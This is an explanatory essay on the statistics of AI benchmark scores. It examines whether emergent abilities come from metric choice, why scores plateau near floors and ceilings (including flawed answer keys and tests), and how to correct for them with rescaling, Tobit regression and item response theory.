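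This follow-up qualifies the 2023 paper, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. In 2024, the Brier score tracked compute no better than the share in step 3 did, so it did not recover the correlation with compute that was lost when the wrong options were counted. The two findings are compatible, since the first is about the average curve and the second is about single questions. But the 2023 paper treated smooth improvement as if it were also predictable, which it isn't always.

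### Thresholds in training loss

The public version of the mirage argument was stronger than the paper's. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper says only that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

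Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer the most direct evidence against the view that sudden jumps are in general an artifact of measurement, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. On each benchmark, the scores of all three fell on a single curve.

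On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A short test doesn't explain the flat stretch, since MMLU has 14,042 questions and a score near 25% has a standard error of less than 0.4 points. The question format doesn't fully explain it either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks stayed flat for longer because they are harder.

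They then repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option showed the same bend near a loss of 2.2. The Brier score did fall earlier, as the mirage argument would predict, but Du and colleagues have a good reply. Consider two models that ignore the question. The first always puts 100% on option A, and the second puts 25% on each of the four options:

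first model: ¼ · 0 + ¾ · (1² + 1²) = 1.5

second model: 0.75² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75

A model can halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the subject. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and the models didn't score that low until the loss crossed the threshold. Du and colleagues apply the same test to the four LaMDA tasks from the 2023 paper. If the plotted scores were divided by the number of options, as they suspect from the values, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, and most of the smooth-looking curve covered models that were no better than chance.

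They propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With a threshold η, performance above chance is zero while the loss is above η and grows as the loss falls below it. For models trained on the same amount of text, the loss follows

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no model can get below, N₀ is a constant and α is now positive. Setting this equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

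N* = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a threshold in size. The threshold is hard to predict because N* in the formula is sensitive to small errors in η − L∞. If α were 0.1, a 10% error in that difference would change N* by a factor of almost three.

This evidence has limits. The continuous metrics covered only two of the four benchmarks. GSM8K requires the exact final number after several steps of reasoning, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain its flat stretch. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and losses from other setups aren't comparable. Du and colleagues could not check the threshold on public models, because the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released the intermediate versions of LLaMA. Scores also rise gradually past the threshold rather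 than jumping.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo evaluated 56 language models and sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty, measured by how well the models below the jump did on them. Their metric was the squared gap between 1 and the right option's share of the probability given to the choices, negated so that higher is better. It ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options, which avoids one problem with the ordinary Brier score.

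On the hard questions, results first got worse with scale and then better. On the easy questions, they got better, then worse, then better again. At scales below the jump, the two trends roughly offset each other. For example, if the easy half of a test went from 35% to 40% and back to 35% while the hard half went from 15% to 10% and back to 15%, the overall score would be 25% at all three sizes. The jump started at about the point where results on the easy questions began to improve again.

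Wu and Lo suggest that on the hard questions, medium-sized models learn to solve a simpler task that gives the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right option is "cold to hot without external energy", but the smaller models gave it only 18% on average. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which is the way heat does flow, because they had learned the physics before they learned to handle the "doesn't".

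This mechanism differs from a floor. The usual S-curve formula assumes that a more able model is at least as likely to get any question right. Here, the larger of two small models does worse on the hard questions, and no correction of the overall score can recover that difference.

Evidence from continuous metrics is mixed. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic still rose sharply under Wu and Lo's metric, but the curve for a set of Persian-language questions became smooth. Wu and Lo found opposing trends on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and they don't claim that every emergent ability works this way. Part of the pattern might also come from the sorting, because the same models were used to identify the hard questions and to plot the dip on them. A question on which those models happened to do badly ends up in the hard group. Sorting with half of the models and plotting the other half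 would be a stricter test.

Wu and Lo also use the split to predict jumps, with a method called Slice-and-Sandwich. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then average the two extrapolations and convert the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the rise, which a fitted sigmoid missed. However, they located the threshold by eye on the full curve and chose the shapes of the two curves after seeing the pattern, which a forecaster with results only from models below the threshold could not have done.

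### Jumps that depend on the random seed

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reviews the mirage debate and concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps while others persist. Its examples of jumps that persist include the "bimodal seed distributions" found by Zhao and colleagues (2025). The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values. A bimodal distribution has two peaks, so some runs that differ only in seed acquire the ability, others don't, and few end up in between.

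Gradual change can look like a sudden jump when a developer trains only one model per size, which is usual because training large models is expensive. Suppose that 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%. The average over many runs rises in equal steps from 13.5% to 81.5%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it appears depends on luck.

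A better metric doesn't help in this case, because the successful and failed runs differ in ability. More runs would help, at least for small models where they are affordable. The plots that started the debate mostly have one model at each size, so they can't show how many of their jumps would move with a different seed.

### Partial credit and whole tasks

The floor explains jumps well on long answers that must match exactly. GPT-3's arithmetic is the clearest case, because the smaller models' success rates were always above zero and fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. The floor explains MMLU less completely. Du and colleagues found a bend there using a continuous metric, and so did Wu and Lo with different models and a different continuous metric, so coarse marking can't be the full explanation. The small models may still have had some ability, because a continuous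 metric can have its own floor. For example, on a four-option test, a model with no knowledge of the subject still assigns the right option a probability of about 25% on average.

Smoother metrics, however, may measure something other than the ability being tested. For example, a model that adds each column separately and never carries will answer 4,216 + 3,547 with 7,753 instead of 7,763, getting three of the four digits right. Edit distance treats this answer as mostly correct, even though the wrong digit shows that the model can't carry. If larger models learn to carry within a narrow range of sizes, edit distance will partly hide the jump that exact match shows.

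There are reasons to expect some thresholds of this kind. Wei and colleagues note that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network whose number of layers is at least proportional to the number of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn language in discrete pieces, and that a task becomes possible once a model has all the pieces it needs. The arithmetic is then the same as for tokens. If a task needs ten skills and a model has each with probability 0.8, it has all ten about 11% of the time, and at 0.95 about 60%. Here the all-or-nothing rule comes from the task, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The cutoff that made the autoencoders jump didn't reflect anything people needed. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments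 of quality have thresholds.

Partial credit or log-probability is better for noticing early that models are improving at a dangerous task, because these scores rise while the success rate is still near zero. But judging whether a model can do the task requires scoring the whole task. Predicting the whole-task score from partial credit or log-probability takes a precise forecast. On a 30-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 98% to 99% raises exact match from 55% to 74%.

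## Does a plateau in scores mean that larger models have stopped improving?

A scaling curve can flatten at the top even though the models are still improving. This can happen because the best models already answer nearly every question that anyone could answer, or because wrong answer keys or broken grading programs reject right answers. A plateau can also mean that ability has stopped rising with size.

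Scores on one test usually aren't enough to tell whether the test is too easy, the test is faulty, or larger models have stopped improving, but other evidence can show which. If the test is too easy, the same models should get clearly different scores on a harder one. If it is faulty, strong models from different developers should fail the same questions, and an expert who checks those questions should find mistakes. If larger models have stopped improving, their scores should level off on other tests too, possibly well below the scores of other models.

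### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnant. Stagnation can end when someone finds a better way to build models. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides for the paper give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles on which models were stuck for years. Claude Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on it (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

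To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the standard error of that gap:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. An index of 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or more.

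The weak point is m, which should be the number of questions but is its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the true number the largest ones would almost never count as saturated. The choice matters a great deal. Take a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 87%:

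| Value of m | Standard error of the gap | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 points | 0.996 | very high |
| 100 (the square root) | 4.5 points | 0.64 | moderate |
| 10,000 (all questions) | 0.45 points | almost 0 | very low |

When Akhtar and colleagues set m to 1 instead of the square root, only 23% of the benchmarks kept their label, and only 18% did when m was the full number of questions. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. So the study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated, but its figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on using the square root.

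The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, although the definition does. It uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so five models bunched around 50% look even more saturated than five bunched around 90%. If the two scores in the example were 50% and 47%, the index would be 0.84. The 29 benchmarks are therefore those on which the top scores are close together, for whatever reason.

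Benchmark age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than 60 months old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. For any given pair of scores, quadrupling the number of questions squares the index, so 0.64 would become 0.41.

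Some popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Free-answer tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Tests with hidden questions did no better than public ones, but there were only four of them, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated until Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for age, since these tests were 16 months newer on average. Tests written by experts, however, were less saturated than other tests of similar age.

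### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, including mislabelled answers and test questions that had leaked into training data. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, so the comparison doesn't show that the problems caused the saturation.

Suppose that 10% of the keys are wrong. The maximum honest score, which a perfect model would get, is then 90%. On a four-option test, let p be the share of questions that a model really gets right, and suppose that its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On a question with a wrong key, it then earns the point with probability (1 − p)/3, and its expected score is

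score = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)/3 ≈ 0.033 + 0.867p

A model that guesses still gets 25%, and a perfect one gets 90%. Between those limits, a ten-point gain in true accuracy raises the score by only 8.7 points. Models with true accuracies of 97% and 99% would score 87.4% and 89.1%. With 500 questions, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the test couldn't reliably separate the two models, even though the first makes three times as many mistakes as the second.

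The 90% limit assumes that the keyed answer to every faulty question is plainly wrong. If half of the faulty questions had two defensible answers instead, a perfect model would pick the keyed one about half the time on those questions and average 92.5% overall. A model that scores clearly above the maximum for correct answers must be reproducing mistakes in the key, most likely because it saw the key in training.

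SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, graded by running tests on the code that a model writes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems (27.6%), choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI (September 2026) in *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings as an example of a plateau caused by the evaluation rather than the models.

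That makes at least 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution and all the other problems were sound, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 83.6%. The real limit could be higher, because correct solutions sometimes happen to pass flawed tests, or lower, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models had failed, and those are the most likely to have broken tests.

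### Score curves and ability curves in two model families

If scores level off only because of the test, a measure of ability without an upper limit should keep rising as models get larger. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built such a measure from 16,108 questions in 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted how often a model succeeded at each level of demand, using only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

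They then drew both kinds of curve for two families: Meta's LLaMA models, and Qwen models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). The score curves flattened on many benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the 100% limit and to obscure or mislabelled questions. But the *ability* curves flattened too, and in both families the step from the second-largest to the largest model brought a clearly smaller return on nearly all of the scales.

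The overall scores provide a rough check on whether the test could be causing the plateau. OpenAI's o1 scored 84.3% on the same questions, so the test's ceiling can't be much lower than that. The logit of a score p, log(p/(1 − p)), undoes the flattening caused by a ceiling of 100%, and log(p/(0.843 − p)) does the same for a ceiling of 84.3%. The last two columns show the gain on each scale per tenfold increase in model size.

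| Model | Score | Gain if the ceiling is 100% | Gain if the ceiling is 84.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 21.6% | | |
| LLaMA 3B | 37.8% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA 11B | 46.3% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA 90B | 64.5% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 405B | 68.3% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.3% | | |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.8% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 74.8% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

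Even with the lowest plausible ceiling, LLaMA's last gain is less than half of the one before it, so the test doesn't explain the slowdown. The Qwen result is less clear because, with the lower ceiling, its last gain is about as large as its first and the middle one is unusually large. The ability curves are better evidence for Qwen, but they are weaker at the top. Zhou and colleagues had few very hard questions, and the best models still solved a fair share of those at level 5, so an ability above 5 comes from extending the fitted curve past the data.

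I'd be wary of reading even the LLaMA result as a limit on what size can do.

The 405B model comes from an earlier release (3.1) than the other four (3.2), so they differ in more than size. The distilled Qwen 14B also scores higher than the 405B model with about a twenty-ninth of the parameters. The plateau seems specific to one way of training models, and one small change in score between the largest models of one family is weak evidence even for that. In the Qwen family, the larger models may be approaching the performance of the teacher model they imitate.

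### Limits that move with the release date

Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size, while training models to reason step by step raised the reasoning scales even in small models. A similar split appears in Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, who used thousands of open models released between 2022 and 2026. They asked how high a score was attainable at a given size and date, taking the 98th percentile of the models' scores instead of the average, a choice with its own problems that a later section covers. Their model is

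logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

where q is the attainable score, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size is β for early models and β + θ for late ones.

| Benchmark | Effect of size, early | Effect of size, late | Attainable at 13B, early | Attainable at 13B, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
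| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

Early models with 13 billion parameters scored no higher than 3% on competition mathematics, but later models of the same size reached 94%. The earlier limit came from how people trained models at the time. Someone who saw only the early models would have concluded that 13 billion parameters were far too few.

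Zhang and colleagues contrast this with MMLU-Pro, where they describe the ceiling for small models as stable and set by size. It is only relatively stable, since the attainable score more than tripled. Their better evidence comes from curves relating attainable scores to training compute, which they fitted to one period's models and checked against the next period's. For MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, more of the new models scored above the curve. The 52% on MMLU-Pro is a limit of the 13B models rather than the test, because larger models score higher on the same questions.

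On MATH, small models now nearly match large ones, which looks as if size had stopped mattering. The table shows the opposite: the late effect of size is *larger* on MATH than on MMLU-Pro. Multiplying by the slope of the S-curve, q(1 − q), converts these effects into points:

MATH: 0.76 × 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 4.3 points

MMLU-Pro: 0.47 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 11.7 points

per unit of x. So the plateau across sizes on MATH comes from the test, which has almost no points left to give.

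The rise from 3% to 94% may partly reflect longer training or exposure to the test questions. Models with the same number of parameters can receive different amounts of training. When Zhang and colleagues plotted MATH scores against training compute, the attainable score rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute, so recent small models probably owe part of their gains to longer training. To look for exposure to test questions, they checked whether models released after AIME 2025, a newer contest, did better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. They found a small positive shift that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). But the check takes the MATH-500 scores as given, so it can't detect inflation in them.

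### Residual error in vision-language models

Some researchers estimate the limit directly, by including in the formula an error that never goes away. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this for 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They fitted

error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language part of the model, R is the number of visual tokens (the pieces in which the image reaches the model), and e is the residual error that would remain if both grew without limit. They made a separate fit for each model series and type of task, 40 in all. In 26 of these the residual error was close to zero, and in 10 it was 20% or more. High values were more common on reasoning tasks (5 of 15 fits) than on perception tasks (5 of 25). Zhao and colleagues call this persistent error a "cognitive ceiling".

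Whether the name fits depends on where the error comes from. If wrong answer keys caused it, every series should have roughly the same residual error on the same test. Their fits to a whole benchmark, MME-RealWorld, gave very different values:

| Series | Residual error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 0.1% | 0.1 to 2% |
| InternVL3 | 36% | 0.1 to 44% |
| InternVL3.5 | 46% | 44 to 48% |
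| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.1% | 0.1 to 6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8% | 0.1 to 34% |

The test's answer key can't explain a range from 0.1 to 46%. It is also hard to believe that InternVL3.5 has a far lower limit on its ability than its predecessor, InternVL2.5. Without the term for visual tokens, the fitted curves give an error at 33 billion parameters of about 48% for InternVL2.5 and 46% for InternVL3.5. The curve for InternVL2.5 has almost no residual error, but its exponent α is only 0.058, so halving the part of the error that depends on size would take a model about 150,000 times larger. In practice, both curves describe a plateau. The data aren't enough to distinguish a limit from a very slow decline, and the fit happened to produce a slow decline for InternVL2.5 and a limit for InternVL3.5.

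Even the narrow interval for InternVL3.5 is misleading, because it was calculated with exponents allowed to be as high as 10. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the maximum to 3, the estimated residual error fell from 46% to 38%, well outside the interval.

The results for single questions are more informative, because they don't depend on extending a curve. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the models and image sizes in a series. In 31% of these pairings of question and series, accuracy averaged less than 20%. About 18% of the questions fell below that level in all five series. Strong models from every series should fail a question with a wrong answer key, so wrong keys could account for at most roughly 18% of the questions, and the rest of the failures must have some other cause.

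Scores can plateau because even a larger model can't read details that were lost when an image was shrunk. On V* Bench, which asks about tiny details in crowded scenes, an InternVL3.5 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 53% to 84% when it received more visual tokens from the original images. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the images to 224 pixels and then enlarged them again, the same increase in tokens raised its score only from 46% to 53%. If scores stopped rising with model size under those conditions, the limit would be in the images.

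The persistent failures also don't look like guessing. With the most compute, average accuracy on them was 8.6%, which is below chance even with eleven options, the most any of the questions had. The models must be settling on particular options that the key marks as wrong. Either a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the key would produce this pattern. In 28% of these cases, the probability of the keyed answer fell by more than five percentage points between the lowest and the highest compute. The keys in those cases are the ones to check first, because Land and Bikel found mislabelled questions by looking for a similar sign, that stronger models disagreed with the key more often.

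## How can scores be corrected for floors and ceilings?

A researcher who knows a test's floor and ceiling can undo part of the distortion they cause. Corrections range from simply changing the units of the score to estimating every model's ability and every question's difficulty together.

### Rescaling for chance and known errors

With a floor c and a ceiling d, the rescaled score is

rescaled score = (score − c) / (d − c)

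On a four-option test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a model that scores 81% has a rescaled score of (0.81 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 80%. Its score is four fifths of the way from guessing to the maximum.

The research organization Epoch AI makes this correction before it combines benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with free-form answers. In the first version, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors, so the ceiling there is 57%, and a raw score of 40% is corrected to 70%. This assumes that a model with the correct answer is marked wrong on every faulty problem. If the ceiling were actually 70%, a raw score of 40% would be corrected to 57%.

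The assumed floor can also be wrong, because models can score below chance. Epoch AI measured average scores of 13 to 15% for three models on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, because the models often didn't put their answers in the required format. Rescaling for chance turns 13% into −16%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) replaces negative values with zero in an index built from the benchmark WeirdML. This biases scores slightly upward. For example, a model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has a standard error of 4.3 points, or 5.8 after rescaling. Replacing its negative results with zero raises its average rescaled score from 0 to about 2.3%.

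### The logit

Rescaling moves the ends of the curve but leaves it S-shaped. To straighten it, take the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), of the rescaled score p. Here are the five models from the earlier example, which gained two units of ability with each tenfold increase in size:

| Relative size | Score | Rescaled score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 1.8% | −4 |
| 10 | 33.3% | 11.9% | −2 |
| 100 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
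| 1,000 | 86.7% | 88.1% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 98.2% | 4 |

The logit recovers the equal steps exactly, but only because these are expected scores without noise. On a real test with 100 questions, the largest model has about a 40% chance of getting 95 or more right. At 95 its rescaled score is 1 and the logit is infinite, and above 95 the logit is undefined. The smallest model has a similar problem at the floor.

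A common fix is to replace a rescaled score of 100% with a slightly lower one, but the result depends on the replacement value. The logit of 99% is 4.6 and the logit of 99.9% is 6.9, a difference larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

### Fitting the number of right answers

A better method leaves the scores alone and puts the limits into the fitted curve. If a model of size x has probability P of getting each question right, then

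P = c + (d − c) · σ(α + βx)

and the probability of k right answers out of n is

C(n, k) · Pᵏ · (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. The researcher picks the α and β that make the observed results most probable. This binomial likelihood needs no special treatment of extreme scores, because 95 right answers out of 100 is simply one possible result. It does assume that the questions are independent and equally difficult.

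The likelihood also shows how little an extreme score says. Suppose a model gets exactly 95 out of 100 on the test above:

| Ability | Expected score | Probability of exactly 95 right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 93.7% | 16% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 18% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 18% |

An ability of 2 is very unlikely, but abilities of 6, 10 or 100 explain the score equally well. A 95% interval starts at about 2.5 and has no upper end. If a Bayesian analysis gives a finite upper end, that limit comes from the prior, the assumption about which abilities were plausible before the test.

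### Censored regression

Economists have an older method for data that stop at a limit, called censored or Tobit regression. It assumes an unobserved score y* that continues past the limits:

y* = α + βx + noise

observed score = c if y* is below c, d if y* is above d, and y* otherwise

For a score between the limits, the likelihood is the usual one for a straight line with normally distributed noise. For a score at the ceiling, the likelihood is the probability that y* is at least d, which is Φ((α + βx − d)/s). Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

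Suppose five models, from smallest to largest, score 45, 65, 85, 95 and 95% on a test with a ceiling of 95%. An ordinary straight line through the scores rises by 13 points per model. Tobit regression treats the last two scores as "95 or more", so it can fit the first three with a slope of 20 points per model.

Ignoring the limits can make predictions much less accurate. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) compared methods in 30 simulated settings. Ordinary least squares, which ignores the limits, had average squared prediction errors nearly double those of the Tobit models or higher. However, the simulated data really were censored, which favors the Tobit models. According to *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018), Tobit models also need strong assumptions about the distribution of the data.

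Benchmark scores often break Tobit regression's assumptions. On a narrow test, scores level off gradually near the ceiling rather than rising in a straight line until they reach it. Their noise also shrinks near the ceiling, whereas Tobit assumes it is constant. Few models score exactly at the limit, and the method treats a model even one point below it as an ordinary, uncensored observation.

Tobit regression works better on a test with a wide range of difficulties, where the middle of the curve is nearly straight, or on a task with a real cutoff, such as a game that ends at level 20. The straight line itself is not a bad description of many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted their collection with both an S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and the two explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. (They used least squares for both, so this was a test of the shape and not of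 Tobit regression.)

### Item response theory

The methods so far use only the total score. Item response theory (IRT) also uses *which* questions a model got right. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each question a difficulty b:

P = σ(θ − b)

If two models take the same questions, the one with more right answers gets the higher ability, and it doesn't matter which questions those were. The two-parameter model adds a steepness a, often called discrimination:

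P = σ(a(θ − b))

A right answer to a question with a high discrimination parameter *a* counts for more, because such questions separate weak models from strong ones more sharply. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) applies a Rasch-type model to METR's tasks and ties each task's difficulty to the time people need to complete it.

The third and fourth parameters are the limits c and d, applied to each question separately. The guessing parameter c stops a lucky answer to a hard question from raising a weak model's estimated ability too much. The slip parameter d stops a careless mistake on an easy question from lowering a strong model's estimate too much. Suppose a model with θ = 2 misses an easy free-answer question with b = −4 and a = 1. Without a slip parameter, the chance of a miss is 0.25%, so one miss is strong evidence that the model is weaker than it seemed. With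 d = 0.95, the chance is 5.2%, and the miss hardly changes the estimate.

The floor c and the ceiling d are both hard to estimate, because c can be estimated only from models far below a question's difficulty and d only from models far above it. A practical solution is to set the floor in advance from the number of answer options, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does.

### Why a model near the ceiling gets a wide interval

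To turn the uncertainty of a score into the uncertainty of an ability, divide the standard error of the score by the slope of the curve. For n questions with the same parameters,

SE(θ) = √(P(1 − P)/n) / (a(d − c) · σ(1 − σ))

where σ stands for σ(a(θ − b)). Statisticians usually write this in terms of the information, which is 1/SE² and can be added up over questions. For one question it is

information = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P))

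With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this simplifies to a² · σ(1 − σ), which is largest when the ability equals the difficulty.

For 100 questions with a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives:

| Ability | Standard error, limits 25% and 95% | Standard error, limits 0 and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

On the test with limits of 25 and 95%, the uncertainty is seven times larger at θ = 4 than at θ = 0. The score itself is actually *more* precise there, with a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 4.9. But one unit of ability is worth only 1.2 points instead of 17.5, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same effect for real benchmarks: the error bar in capability depends on where the model sits on the S-curve. (Near the ends, the symmetric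 interval from this formula is only a rough guide, because the real one can be unlimited on one side.)

No correction can restore information that the test didn't collect. Measuring the model at θ = 4 as precisely as the one at θ = 0 would take about 4,900 questions of the same kind, or 100 questions of difficulty 4. Steeper questions help only if their difficulty is close to the model's ability. For a model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty, with limits of 0 and 100%, a question with a = 3 provides about a fifth as much information as one with a = 1.

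### Item Response Scaling Laws

Truong and colleagues combined IRT with scaling laws in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The usual two-step method, from compute to loss and from loss to score, takes seven fitted numbers for each combination of training recipe and benchmark. Their method, Item Response Scaling Laws, fits a straight line for ability and passes it through the curve of every question:

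θ = u + v · log C

score = average over the questions of σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

Here C is training compute, u and v are the recipe's parameters, and aⱼ and bⱼ are question j's parameters. Once we have estimated the question parameters from earlier models' results, we only need to estimate u and v for a new recipe.

The main version doesn't use right-or-wrong marks. It uses the probability R that the model gives to the right option, and assumes that

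R ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), with μ = σ(a(θ − b))

The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ, and a larger φ gives less scatter around it. The Beta-IRT model adds information near the floor because it records near misses, which right-or-wrong marking discards.

In a simulation with the one-parameter model, Beta-IRT recovered the question difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while right-or-wrong marks required at least 64. But the simulated probabilities had a standard error of only 0.01. Measuring a 50% success rate that precisely would take 2,500 sampled answers to the question.

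The main experiment used 6,612 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved during and after training. The models had 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 mixtures of data. Truong and colleagues had the checkpoints' results on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They calibrated the questions using models trained on five of the mixtures, then estimated the abilities of models trained on the other 20 from 50 questions per benchmark. The method chooses each question to be informative about the current estimate of the model's ability. They describe this as a 99.9% reduction in questions, but 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks is 500 in total, a 98.7% reduction.

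The experiment tested whether results from small models could predict which of two data mixtures would be better at 1 billion parameters. Beta-IRT did about as well as the usual method on MMLU and the two ARC benchmarks when both used probabilities. It did better than the alternatives on four other benchmarks, but failed to find a useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to questions that are too alike in difficulty and steepness. But according to the information formula, similar difficulty isn't a problem in itself, because the best test for one model has every question at exactly that model's level. To cause the failures, the questions would also have to be too easy, too hard or too flat for the models in the experiment.

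Truong and colleagues also successfully used abilities estimated on ARC-Easy to predict the scaling curve on the harder ARC-Challenge, without looking at the new models' answers to its questions. This helps forecasters whose models still score near the floor of the harder test. But the method needs other models' answers to the harder questions to estimate those questions' difficulty, so it can't forecast scores on a new benchmark. Difficulties measured with one prompt or setup also may not apply to another.

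In a smaller experiment, Truong and colleagues studied repeated attempts by 12 models on 120 questions, with up to 2,500 answers per question. Abilities estimated from 50 attempts per question predicted success over many attempts better than the raw success rates did. But they removed questions with extremely low success rates, so the experiment provides little evidence about models at the floor.

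### Joining benchmarks into one index

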